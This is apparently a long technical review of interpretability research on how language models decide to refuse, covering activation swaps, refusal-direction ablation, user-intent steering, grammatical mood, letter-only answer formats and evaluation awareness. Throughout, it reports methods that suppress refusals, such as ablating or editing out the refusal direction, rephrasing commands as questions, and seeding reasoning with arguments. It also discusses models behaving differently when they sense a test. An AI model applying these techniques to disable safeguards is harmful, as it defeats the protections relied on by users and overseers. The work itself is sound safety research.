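Three directions might miss much of the model's information about morality. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built a larger set from the differences between paired moral and neutral texts, and ranked the directions by how much of the variation each explains. The test swapped the top 1, 3, 8 and 16 directions, and added 19 pairs for a total of 42.

| Directions swapped (k) | Moral judgment | Refusal, all 42 pairs (95% interval) | Refusal, first 23 pairs | Refusal, 19 new pairs |
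|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Swapping the harmfulness direction alone gave a refusal coefficient of 0.33. As the swapped subspace widened, its effect on moral judgment kept growing, while its effect on refusal leveled off after three directions, near the level for harmfulness alone. Refusal leveled off in each of the two sets of pairs. The judgment figures come from a single subset of pairs common to all the analyses, so the new pairs provide no separate replication of them.

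With all 16 directions swapped, about 76 percent of the swap's effect on refusal still came from outside the moral subspace, compared with 34 percent for judgment.

The top direction alone (first row) captures 97 percent of the average difference between the moral and neutral texts, so a difference-in-means direction would point almost the same way. That direction would separate moral texts from neutral ones, but swapping the top direction barely affected even the model's moral judgment.

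### How much of the effect is harm

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on perceived harm and not on the broader moral content that the model's moral judgments depend on. The evidence that refusal does not depend on this broader content is better than the evidence that it depends on harm. The harm direction reproduces only a third of the full swap's effect on refusal. Even if the harm direction and the 16 moral directions did not overlap and their effects added, together they would account for 57 percent. The rest could come from harm that the model represents along other directions, but it could also come from the request's topic or wording, which twins cannot match perfectly.

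The paper also attributes to harm almost all of the moral subspace's effect on refusal, because swapping harm alone had nearly the same effect as swapping the whole subspace (−0.0261, against −0.0282). But the harm direction lies only partly inside the moral subspace, so the two swaps could have similar effects for different reasons. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the subspace and swapped what was left, the refusal reading still moved by −0.0133, almost half the effect of swapping the whole subspace. That estimate is smaller than the 0.0238 the experiment could reliably detect, but its interval excludes zero, so moral content unrelated to harm may also have a small effect.

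The gap between judgment and refusal is also uncertain. For the three-dimensional subspace, it was 0.21 in the pooled data, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling it would take about 140 pairs. With 16 directions the gap is 0.42, but the paper gives no interval for it. The refusal interval for 16 directions ends at 0.41, well below judgment's 0.66. This supports a real difference, but the comparison doesn't account for uncertainty in the judgment figure.

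Another problem is that the refusal reading measures a position along a direction, not how often the model refuses. OLMo-3 refused only about 17 percent of the most harmful requests in a set graded by the severity of the user's intent. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its refusal direction contrasts refused with accepted requests or harmful with harmless ones. If it contrasts harmful with harmless requests, the reading partly measures harm, and swapping the harm direction would change the reading even if harm had no influence on the decision to refuse.

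### Few dimensions at the decision token

OLMo-3's refusal direction lies almost entirely outside the moral subspace. Only 0.10 of its length projects into it, which might seem to show that refusal has little to do with morality. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, explains why a low projection proves little at the decision token. The argument starts from the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

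PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their principal axes. PR is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten axes, and close to 1 if one axis has nearly all of it. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but at the decision token PR was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B. In the first three models, PR was between about 27 and 97 at positions within the request.

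Reblitz-Richardson checked whether the test could detect moral content by taking directions known to be moral and measuring how far each projected into the span of the others. At OLMo-3's decision token, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction typically has about √(3/n) of its length inside a given three-dimensional subspace, which is 0.45 for n = 14.7. Random directions with the same pattern of variance as the activations reached 0.557 at their 95th percentile. Since the known moral directions did no better than random ones, a low score at this token cannot show that a direction has no moral content.

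Two directions from the same token can still be compared. The refusal and judgment directions had a cosine similarity of 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama, all below the level that random directions reach in a space this narrow. This shows that the two signals are distinct, but they may still have the same causes. Llama has the lowest similarity and also the strongest evidence of shared causes.

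### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

In Llama, swapping moral directions at layer 12 of 32 reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment. Swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to depend on much the same moral content as judgment. At layer 12, OLMo-3's coefficients for refusal (0.43) and judgment (0.53) were only 0.10 apart, so the contrast between the two models is smaller than the main results suggest.

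Ablation also affected the models differently. Removing Llama's refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 47.5 percent. It also lowered accuracy on 48 moral judgment questions from 0.75 to 0.604 (from 36 correct answers to 29), while ablating random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747. Half-strength ablation reduced correct answers by four but left the refusal rate at 90 percent. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, ablation eliminated refusals on the same set of requests, and changes in moral judgment were within the range for random directions.

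A direction that carried only refusal should not affect moral judgment. Llama's direction therefore probably mixes refusal with moral content or represents something that both depend on.

Reblitz-Richardson classes Qwen as indeterminate. The refusal coefficient was 0.54 when 16 directions were swapped and 0.38 when only the harm direction was swapped, so refusal appears to depend on more than that one direction. With 16 directions swapped, the refusal coefficient was 0.12 below the judgment coefficient, but the interval for this gap (−0.04 to 0.25) includes zero, and only 19 pairs were available.

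For GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, the evidence is only correlational. At the instruction token, its refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977, but Reblitz-Richardson gives this little weight because both came from overlapping sets of prompts. Within the chain of thought, the refusal direction had a similarity of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the swap test on this model because the test requires that changing a small subspace can change refusal, and ablating a single direction had not done so cleanly. Ablating one direction reversed 4 percent of refusals, another reversed none, and a third removed 88 percent but made the text incoherent.

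### Early and late commitment

The choice of layer 12 for Llama came from a test of where the refusal decision becomes fixed. Reblitz-Richardson replaced harmful content with harmless content at different layers. This lowered the refusal reading by 0.12 at layer 8, 0.11 at layer 12 and 0.20 at layer 14, but by only 0.014 at layer 16, indistinguishable from zero. The paper calls this pattern early commitment. In OLMo-3, the same replacement at layer 16 lowered the reading by 0.62, so its refusal decision becomes fixed at or after that layer.

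Comparing the models without allowing for this difference produced a misleading result. Reblitz-Richardson compared the effect of adding harmful content with that of removing it:

A = (|effect of adding| − |effect of removing|) ÷ (|effect of adding| + |effect of removing|)

At layer 16, A was 0.82 in Llama and −0.20 in OLMo-3, which made it look as if Llama's refusal could be switched on but not off. At layer 12, A was −0.28 in Llama and −0.54 in OLMo-3, and Llama's interval included zero. Most of the apparent difference between the models came from testing Llama at too late a layer.

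"Commitment" may still be too strong a word. Adding harmful content at layer 16 raised Llama's refusal reading by 0.142, which should not have happened if the model could commit to complying as firmly as to refusing by that layer. It is more accurate to say that once the model has computed a refusal, the refusal no longer depends on the harm signal, but a new harm signal can still start one.

Other studies, using different interventions, suggest that later layers matter too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used several methods to train Llama-3.1-8B to refuse, then swapped activations one layer at a time. With two of the methods, the effect on refusal was lowest at layer 12 and then rose through the late layers. They suggest that early layers recognize harm and layers from about 16 onward carry out the refusal. This is compatible with early commitment if the late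 layers act on a decision already made. In Gemma-2-9B, Khindkar and Povarova found that removing harm-related features had almost no effect on refusals at layer 9 but a clear effect at layer 20. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steering models toward a compliant persona suppressed refusal. Reintroducing the refusal signal in late layers restored refusals, but reintroducing it in an earlier layer did not, so an early refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal.

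A reasoning model's decision to refuse can also change as it writes its reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all 7 requests tested. Arguments that a request was harmless reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat.

### A failed control for the harm direction

The interpretation of the swap results depends on the harm direction representing perceived harm. Reblitz-Richardson tried to confirm this with the reply inversion task of Zhao and colleagues, in which a model says whether a request could cause harm. Steering along the harm direction changed 33 percent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the experiment had no matched random control.

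Reblitz-Richardson later ran that control on Llama, with 100 requests and 20 random directions of the same size. This time the harm direction changed no answers, and it pushed the model toward calling requests safe. Random directions changed up to about 61 percent of answers at one strength and 83 percent at another. The model had only slightly favored its original answers, so almost any large disturbance could reverse them. The steering vectors were also half the size of the residual stream or equal to it, which was enough to put the model into an unnatural state.

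The Llama result therefore does not support the claim that the direction encodes perceived harm. The Qwen result was never checked with the same control, so it remains unconfirmed. Neither test used OLMo-3, the model for which the swap experiment depends most on the direction being labeled correctly. OLMo-3's direction is known only to separate harmful twins from harmless ones, which a direction for topic or wording could also do.

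### An ablation that raised refusals

An appendix table seems to contradict the basic ablation result. Reblitz-Richardson removed several directions, one at a time, from the output of OLMo-3's layer 16 at every token. The test used 100 harmful requests and 120 moral judgment questions.

| Direction removed | Requests refused | Changed from accepted to refused | Changed from refused to accepted | Moral judgment accuracy |
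|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | – | – | 0.742 |
| Refusal | 78 | 33 | 17 | 0.750 |
| Moral judgment | 74 | 12 | 0 | 0.758 |
| Random (five directions) | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0.733 to 0.750 |

Ablating the refusal direction increased refusals from 62 to 78. It turned 33 of the 38 accepted requests into refusals and 17 refusals into acceptances (62 + 33 − 17 = 78). The new refusals may have occurred because zero was not a neutral value. If the accepted requests had strongly negative values along the direction, setting them to zero would have moved them toward refusal. This would not explain the 17 new acceptances, but those replies all began with "Certainly, however" and redirected the user, so they may not have been real compliance.

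A different form of ablation did remove refusals. Reblitz-Richardson edited the model's weights so that they could no longer write the direction into the residual stream. Refusals on the same requests fell from 57.5 percent to zero, though they were scored with a different setup. The paper bases its claims about removing refusal on this version. Because the two forms of ablation gave different results, a report of ablating "the refusal direction" is incomplete unless it says where and how the direction was ablated.

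The moral judgment row is harder to reconcile with the paper's main conclusion. Removing the judgment direction raised refusals by 12 percentage points (interval 6 to 19), while removing the refusal direction left moral judgment unchanged. We would expect this asymmetry if judgment were upstream of refusal and normally suppressed it. The judgment direction might instead carry another signal close to the refusal decision, and Reblitz-Richardson does not decide between the two explanations.

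### Refusal directions before and after post-training

Reblitz-Richardson claims that post-training built a new refusal signal in OLMo-3. The evidence is that the refusal direction has low similarity to its nearest equivalent in the base model, the version before post-training. Directions estimated from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise cannot explain the low similarity. Across 13 late checkpoints of pretraining, the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the base model was not gradually approaching the later direction.

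In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea by computing a refusal direction in each base model and ablating it in the corresponding chat model.

| Chat model | Harmful requests refused, no ablation | Own direction ablated | Base model's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |

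The base model's direction had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen it removed most refusals, although Du and colleagues say it had little effect there too. When added on harmless requests, the base direction caused fewer refusals than the chat model's own direction in all three models (8 percent versus 100 in Llama, 9 versus 75 in Gemma, and 27 versus 68 in Qwen). By contrast, a direction that separates true statements from false ones transferred almost perfectly in Llama, where the base model's version changed the chat model's true-or-false answers about as well as the chat model's own.

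Base models may still have a mechanism for refusal despite these failures. The base Llama model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, so a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts would mostly capture harm or topic rather than refusal. Du and colleagues also report that transfer works in the opposite direction, where a chat model's refusal direction controls refusal in the base model. The base model's later layers can therefore already turn that signal into a refusal. Post-training may have taught the model to produce the signal for harmful requests without having to build everything that responds to it.

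Two other studies connect the direction to how the model was trained. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the direction partly matches the changes produced by training on the first words of refusals. This suggests that the direction reflects how the model begins its reply as well as what the model detects in the request. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base models with three different methods, and the resulting refusal directions differed from the base model's and from one another. The direction from training on written safety reasoning differed most from the other two.

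## User intent and task framing as causes of refusal

A model may refuse a request from one user and accept it from another, or refuse a command but answer a question with the same content. The user's apparent intent and the form of the request are therefore candidate gating variables, as is perceived harm.

In the toy model used earlier to explain mediation, the refusal signal was r = 1.5h + u, where h is perceived harm and u is everything else that pushes toward or away from refusal. To allow for context, we can replace the fixed 1.5 with a variable k:

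r = k·h + u

Context can then reduce refusal in three ways. It can lower h, so that the model detects less harm. It can lower u, which reduces the refusal signal by the same amount for every request. Or it can lower k, the link between harm and refusal, which reduces the signal only for requests in which the model detects harm. A lower refusal rate could result from any of these, so telling them apart requires a harm judgment made in the changed context and a continuous refusal score for both harmful and harmless requests. None of the studies below took all of these measurements, so most of them only narrow down the possibilities.

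### A user vector that researchers can read and write

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied what models infer about their users by asking the models multiple-choice questions after a conversation, such as whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, income and trust in AI. The researchers call the model's answer probabilities its beliefs, and averaged them over several wordings and answer orders.

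Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two frozen copies of the same model. The teacher reads the conversation, while the student sees only a question about the user. One trainable matrix, A, compresses the teacher's activation at the last token into a user vector v with 128 entries. A second, B, writes that vector into the student's activation:

v = A·h(teacher)

h′(student) = h(student) + B·v

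Here h stands for an activation, not for perceived harm. The student has no other access to the conversation, so whatever it needs to answer correctly must pass through v. Training changes only A and B, and minimizes

L = average over c and a of D( b(c, a) ‖ b̂(c, a) )

where b(c, a) is the model's belief about attribute a after reading conversation c, and b̂(c, a) is the student's answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. In words, training looks for the 128 numbers that best let a model that has not read the conversation answer as if it had.

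Holmov and colleagues change a belief by subtracting the average user vector for one kind of user from the average for another and injecting the difference through B. They tested 86 such changes and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Model | Learned user vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

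The learned vector's advantage depends on where B writes. When the researchers replaced B with a random matrix of the same kind, the flip rate on Llama was lower for 85 of the 86 changes. The advantage does not come from extra information in the vector, since classifiers predict the attributes slightly less well from it than from the raw activations.

However, training had rewarded A and B for changing answers to these same multiple-choice questions, so a high flip rate partly reflects that training. Testing whether the model also uses this information in refusing requests would require a task outside the training.

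### From inferred intent to refusal

Holmov and colleagues ran such a test on Llama, using a benchmark of harmful requests. Moving the user intent vector from adversarial toward benign lowered refusals from 98 to 62 percent, with the text of the requests unchanged. Changing the user's inferred gender lowered refusals to 87 percent, as did random vectors of the same size. Any disturbance this large would therefore account for about 11 of the 36 percentage points, leaving 25 that are specific to the user intent vector. The random figure is an average over only three vectors.

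The intent direction also predicted refusal without steering. A classifier that used only a prompt's position along that direction was right on about 88 percent of 390 prompts.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that inferred intent influences refusal independently of the request itself. But their experiment held constant only the wording of the request, not how the model interpreted it. A request for help with fraud is evidence both that the user means harm and that the request is harmful, and the training data rarely include one without the other. The data consisted of about 27,000 ordinary conversations and 31,000 prompts from an adversarial collection, so the contrast between benign and adversarial users probably overlaps heavily with the contrast between the two sources. The resulting direction could encode the harmfulness of the request or the style of a jailbreak as well as the user's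 intent. Either would predict refusal, and steering either could reduce it. Holmov and colleagues did not ask the steered model whether the requests were harmful, so their result does not show whether the intervention lowered h, u or k.

Even as a description of the user, "intent" may be too narrow. Four of the steering directions were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. They ran from adversarial to benign intent, from skepticism to trust in AI, from low to high tolerance of AI errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. These are different traits, since someone can distrust AI without wanting to hurt anyone. Holmov and colleagues therefore treat the intent vector as a proxy for the whole cluster. Steering one attribute on Llama also flipped an average of 37 percent of its answers about the other twelve attributes.

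The gender control shows that changes to the inferred user do not all reduce refusal equally, but it cannot separate intent from trust or hostility. A broad impression that the user is hostile or the conversation is an attack fits the results at least as well as a specific judgment of intent. A crossed design could test this with harmful requests from users who have an evident good reason and harmless requests from users who are openly hostile. An intent direction estimated only from harmful requests would contain much less of the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

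### Personas, stated and inferred

An earlier paper, *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), tested whether refusal depends on the apparent user by steering Llama 2 13B along directions for user personas such as "altruistic" or "selfish". Without steering, the model answered 39 percent of a set of indirectly worded harmful requests. Subtracting the "selfish user" direction raised this to 52 percent, while steering against a refusal direction raised it only to about 42 percent.

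Ghandeharioun and colleagues then inserted the steered activations into a separate prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. Subtracting the selfish direction led the model to describe more innocent motives and often a more innocent request. If these descriptions reflect how the model read the request, the persona lowered h. The descriptions might also reflect a general push toward favorable language, because one of the tests compared only the probabilities of the words "good" and "bad".

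The comparison between steering the persona and steering refusal is harder to interpret because the selfish direction had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the refusal direction, so the two interventions pushed the model in nearly the same direction. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that such similarities help predict a persona's effect on refusal. But the similarity also makes it doubtful that the experiment manipulated two separate variables. Some of the overlap may come from the method, which built every direction by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to questions. Directions built to predict "yes" resembled one another whatever the question was about.

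Telling the model about the user had different effects from steering. Most antisocial descriptions of the user reduced the number of answers, but "curious" was the only prosocial description that clearly increased it. Both kinds also made the model refuse more of the harmless requests. Holmov and colleagues found a similar difference inside their models. Classifiers trained on explicit statements about users scored 0.98 or 0.99 on other such statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on attributes that the model had inferred from natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Results from experiments that state the user's identity may therefore generalize poorly to identities that a model infers.

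*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that explicit identity statements led to different refusal rates for different groups, while prompts written in a group's dialect produced fewer refusals for every group. Dialect changes the wording of the request as well as the apparent author, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of identity.

Refusal rates can also miss an effect of the user's identity. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 borderline requests along with the user's email address and a short note on their background. On average, the model refused well-known AI researchers about as often as ordinary users, but its other reactions varied by person. With one researcher it expressed suspicion 7.3 percentage points less often than with ordinary users and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. With another it expressed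 suspicion 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often. These are striking cases picked from 280 identities, so they probably overstate the typical effect, but they show why a study of the user's influence should score the amount of help as well as count refusals. Zhong and colleagues also found that the models' reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1 percent of trials across their main tasks, so the written reasoning would rarely reveal its influence.

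### Commands and other grammatical forms

A request's grammatical form is a less obvious clue to harm than who wrote it, so an effect of form is more surprising. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other forms with the same meaning and tested 16 models. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer. Across the models, this share was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for each model's most vulnerable form than for the commands.

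To check whether the models still represented the harm, Klerings and colleagues trained a probe on commands and applied it to the other forms. Its accuracy stayed at about 70 percent, where guessing would give 50. This is evidence that h had not fallen much, although a probe with that accuracy could miss a moderate decline.

Klerings and colleagues then looked for the cause in a small Gemma 2 model. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that is more active for commands and that should strengthen the refusal signal. When they amplified it, the model refused every harmful request that it had accepted in another form, compared with 18 percent when they amplified random features. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse 49 to 66 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. They infer that refusal works like a "soft AND-gate" that needs both harm and a commanding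 form. In the terms used here, the form would change k.

A change in u explains the same results. In the toy model, the refusal score is s = 2r + 0.5h and the model refuses above 2. With k fixed at 1.5, this is

s = 3.5h + 2u

Suppose an unusual form sets u to −0.8. A fully harmful request then scores 1.9, and the model accepts it. Raising u by 1, as amplifying the feature might, brings the score to 3.9, and the model refuses. After the same increase, a harmless request that sounds harmful scores 2.5 if h = 0.6, and the model refuses it, but scores 1.8 if h = 0.4, and the model accepts it. The increase flips every harmful request from acceptance to refusal but only some of the harmless ones, even though the form does not affect the link between harm and refusal. To support the claim that the feature acts as a gate, researchers would have to show that it raises the refusal score more for harmful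 requests than for harmless ones, not just that it flips more of them.

The 100 percent figure is also partly due to selection. Klerings and colleagues chose features predicted to raise the refusal signal, and set the strength so that the signal would cross the level typical of refusals. The opposite test, suppressing the feature in harmful commands, is closer to its ordinary role. This ended 23 percent of refusals, and only 8 percent of the commands then produced harmful content. Most refusals of commands therefore do not depend on this one feature.

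Their evidence about training is more persuasive. Three open post-training datasets consisted largely of commands. When the researchers trained on more varied forms, the worst-case share of successful attacks fell from 85 to 8 percent without a loss of general ability. The original dependence on form seems to have been learned from unbalanced examples.

### Statements, questions and restored commitment

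A question can mention a harmful claim without endorsing it, so it may be reasonable for a model to treat questions more leniently than statements. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, tested whether this leniency disappears once the user's endorsement is clear again. They compared three versions of the same message: a direct statement, a question, and a question with a separate affirmation that restored the endorsement. If refusal depends on the meaning of the whole message, the model should treat the first and third versions alike.

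In 108 matched sets, an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 29.6 percent of the statements, 8.3 percent of the questions and 19.4 percent of the reaffirmed questions. The affirmation restored about half of the refusals lost when statements were rephrased as questions. Commercial image generators that blocked many direct statements showed the same pattern.

Xu and colleagues examined the difference in 13 sets where the model had refused only the statement. Its replies to the reaffirmed versions endorsed the original claim in all 13 cases, while none of its 12 valid replies to the plain questions did. The model therefore registered the restored endorsement but still did not refuse, which is evidence that it did not simply misunderstand the message. The result is weaker evidence that h returned to its original level, because they measured endorsement in the replies and did not separately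 measure how harmful the model judged each version to be.

Next, they copied activations from the statement into the run on the reaffirmed question, at layer 52 of 64 and over the last 21 tokens of the prompt. Refusal returned in 12 of the 13 cases. A swap this late and broad replaces most of what could still affect the reply, so the result is weak evidence about which variable matters. They therefore split the difference between the two versions into a part along the line from statement to question and a part perpendicular to it.

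| What they added to the reaffirmed question | Cases in which refusal returned |
|---|---|
| The whole difference | 12 of 13 |
| The part along the statement–question line | 11 of 13 |
| That part without its refusal-direction component | 1 of 13 |
| The part at right angles to the line | 0 of 13 |
| Random directions of matched size | 0 of 13 |

The reaffirmed question mostly lacked a component along the refusal direction. On 105 other samples, turning a statement into a question usually lowered the value along that direction, and the affirmation recovered 63 percent of the drop. When Xu and colleagues added the effective component to plain questions, refusal returned in none of the 13 cases because the value started lower. When they also made up for that lower start, refusal returned in 11 of the 13. These results are consistent with a graded signal that produces refusal once it passes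 a threshold.

The framing therefore changed the refusal signal, through either u or k. Xu and colleagues built the refusal direction by contrasting refused with accepted inputs from a pool of statements and questions, which is a weakness because the model refuses statements more often. The refused group probably contained more statements, so the direction may partly encode whether a message is a statement. Questions would then score lower on it even if the refusal signal were unchanged. The interventions still show that the direction can restore refusals, but the 63 percent may overstate or understate how much of the signal recovers. Estimating the direction from statements alone would avoid this problem.

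### Answers restricted to a letter

Benchmarks of hazardous knowledge often use multiple-choice questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared these with open-ended versions of the same questions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused in open-ended form. Their multiple-choice accuracy on those questions was about the same as on questions they never refused. A multiple-choice score therefore measures what a model knows, but is poor evidence of whether it would refuse to share it.

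The instruction to reply with only a letter was decisive in reducing refusals. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of a typical refusal opening was about 0.5 with the answer options alone and about 0.05 when this instruction was added.

Epifantsev and colleagues propose that, in multiple-choice questions, a fast process for choosing an answer letter displaces a slower one that leads to refusal. They estimated Llama's output at each layer and found that its choice of letter becomes fixed between layers 15 and 18. In open-ended questions, the probability of refusing rises gradually from about layer 11. When they disabled ten attention heads that promote answer letters, the probability that the response would begin with a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had almost no effect.

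That rise supports some competition between the two processes, but it restores only about a tenth of the 0.5 seen without the instruction. The heads' position also counts against them as the main cause, because they lie in layers 24 to 31 and the multiple-choice prompts already differed at layer 11. At that layer, the activations for usually refused questions had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones while the model reads a prompt, so something other than these heads must have kept the similarity low at layer 11. In Qwen, the difference in similarity was small, and disabling the heads did not bring refusals back.

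The format reduces the reading along the refusal direction, at least in Llama. The study doesn't establish whether perceived harm falls too, because the direction was derived from refused and accepted prompts that probably also differed in harmfulness. Asking the models separately, in both formats, whether each question was dangerous would help settle this. Including a letter that means "I decline to answer" would also help. Without one, a model can refuse only by breaking the format, so the low refusal rate may partly reflect models following the format.

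### Remarks about being tested

QwQ-32B refused less often when Feng and colleagues suppressed the neurons linked to its remarks about being tested. They distinguished three ways this intervention could reduce refusal: it removes the written remarks, it may weaken an awareness of being tested that the model does not write down, and it changes the neurons' own contribution along the refusal direction.

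They estimated the shares by comparing three refusal rates: A without intervention, B with the plain intervention, and C with the version that preserved the neurons' output along the refusal direction. The total change splits as

B − A = (C − A) + (B − C)

B − C is the effect of the neurons' contribution along the refusal direction. C − A is split according to whether the original run mentioned a test. With 10,000 neurons, A was 59.7 percent, B was 54.0 percent and C was 57.3 percent. The refusal direction accounted for 57 percent of the drop from A to B (interval 35 to 83), and runs that mentioned a test accounted for 4 percent. The other 39 percent came from runs that didn't mention one. That 39 percent is an upper limit on the role of unwritten awareness of testing, because any other internal change would count toward it too.

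Stated awareness and refusal can also change separately. On a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, intervening on only 1,000 neurons greatly reduced remarks about testing but left refusal near its usual level. Steering along an evaluation-awareness direction, the method used in earlier studies, lowered refusals from 31.0 to 23.1 percent, while the share of runs with remarks fell only from 14.0 to 11.0 percent, a decline that chance could explain. If refusal depended mainly on these remarks, removing most of them should have reduced refusals more than removing a few.

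The clearest effect here is on the refusal signal, and it comes at least partly from neurons that serve two functions rather than from the model's stated belief. Feng and colleagues did not measure perceived harm (h), so a change in it could account for some of the rest of the drop.

Unwritten awareness is difficult to measure. When Feng and colleagues intervened on 30,000 neurons, their probe for it fell by 1.98 units on prompts, but it also fell by 1.07 units when they intervened on random neurons. A more general problem is that benchmarks look different from ordinary chats. Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) addressed this with a crossed design that included ordinary user queries rewritten as benchmark items and test material in conversational form. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Devbunova found that standard probes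 mostly track prompt format, although training on suitably paired prompts recovers a genuine signal about context.

This matters because prompt format itself affects refusal. A standard probe should read high on multiple-choice questions, which Llama and Qwen almost never refused when they had to answer with a letter. Across a mixed set of prompts, measured awareness could therefore correlate with more refusal or less, depending on how many of the prompts look like an exam.

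## Knowledge, confidence and declining to answer

Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer. These refusals are a useful test case because researchers can check the suspected cause against fact, whereas whether a request is harmful is partly a matter of judgment. For example, there is no country called Norlandia, and the cotangent of −540° is undefined. The check is still indirect, since a real place can be as unfamiliar to a model as an invented one.

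A direction that changes how often a model declines to answer could encode either the model's lack of knowledge or the act of declining. A direction can also track the lack of knowledge perfectly but have little effect on what the model does.

### Detecting invented names

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random invented item above a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. One attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993, so the model seems to represent how familiar a name is. Yet it made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things.

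The researchers then tried to make the model refuse by strengthening this signal. The difference in means between the two sets also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model fabricate more. Directions built from the output weights, which give each word a direction that makes it more likely, worked better. For the detection direction, the researchers averaged the directions of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "Paris". They built the refusal direction the same way, contrasting words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes". The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the detection direction, an angle of about 83 degrees, and −0.06 with the difference in means.

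The word lists alone could explain the 0.12. Both directions promote "I" and demote "The", while one promotes "It" and the other demotes it. The detection direction averages five words on each side and the refusal direction four. If all the word vectors had equal length and different words were unrelated, the cosine would be

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) ÷ √(10/25 × 8/16) ≈ 0.11

The same lists would give a similar value in any model. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. The values in Gemma 2-2B were almost identical before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). They take this consistency as a sign of a general separation between detecting and acting, but shared words could produce much of it.

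"Failed control" also overstates the behavioral result. Adding the word-based detection direction cut fabrication from about 70 to 40 percent, and the model still answered all 50 real questions. In a small test with 20 invented names, the model refused 60 percent without steering, 85 percent with the detection direction, and 80 percent with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. A direction rotated 15 degrees from detection toward refusal raised refusals from 13 to 60 percent on 30 subtler inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora. Galeone and colleagues did not report results for the unrotated direction on those questions, so the rotation may have contributed little to the gain.

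### Perpendicular directions can still be connected

The four models had similar geometry but behaved very differently. When asked about invented things, the two Gemma models mostly fabricated answers, Qwen 2.5-1.5B refused about 40 percent of the questions, and Llama 3.2-1B refused all of them. Galeone and colleagues argue that the detection direction cannot mediate Llama's refusals, because it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

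The angle cannot support this conclusion, because a layer can read one direction and write to another. Suppose d carries unfamiliarity, r carries refusal, and the two are at right angles. A layer might compute

x′ = x + w · max(0, d · x − t) · r

where t is a threshold and w is the strength of the connection. If w is 0, the model registers that a name is unfamiliar and answers anyway. If w is large, it refuses. The directions are perpendicular in both cases, so their angle reveals nothing about w. A low cosine is also what we would expect of a cause and an effect that the model stores separately, such as harmfulness and refusal in the account of Zhao and colleagues.

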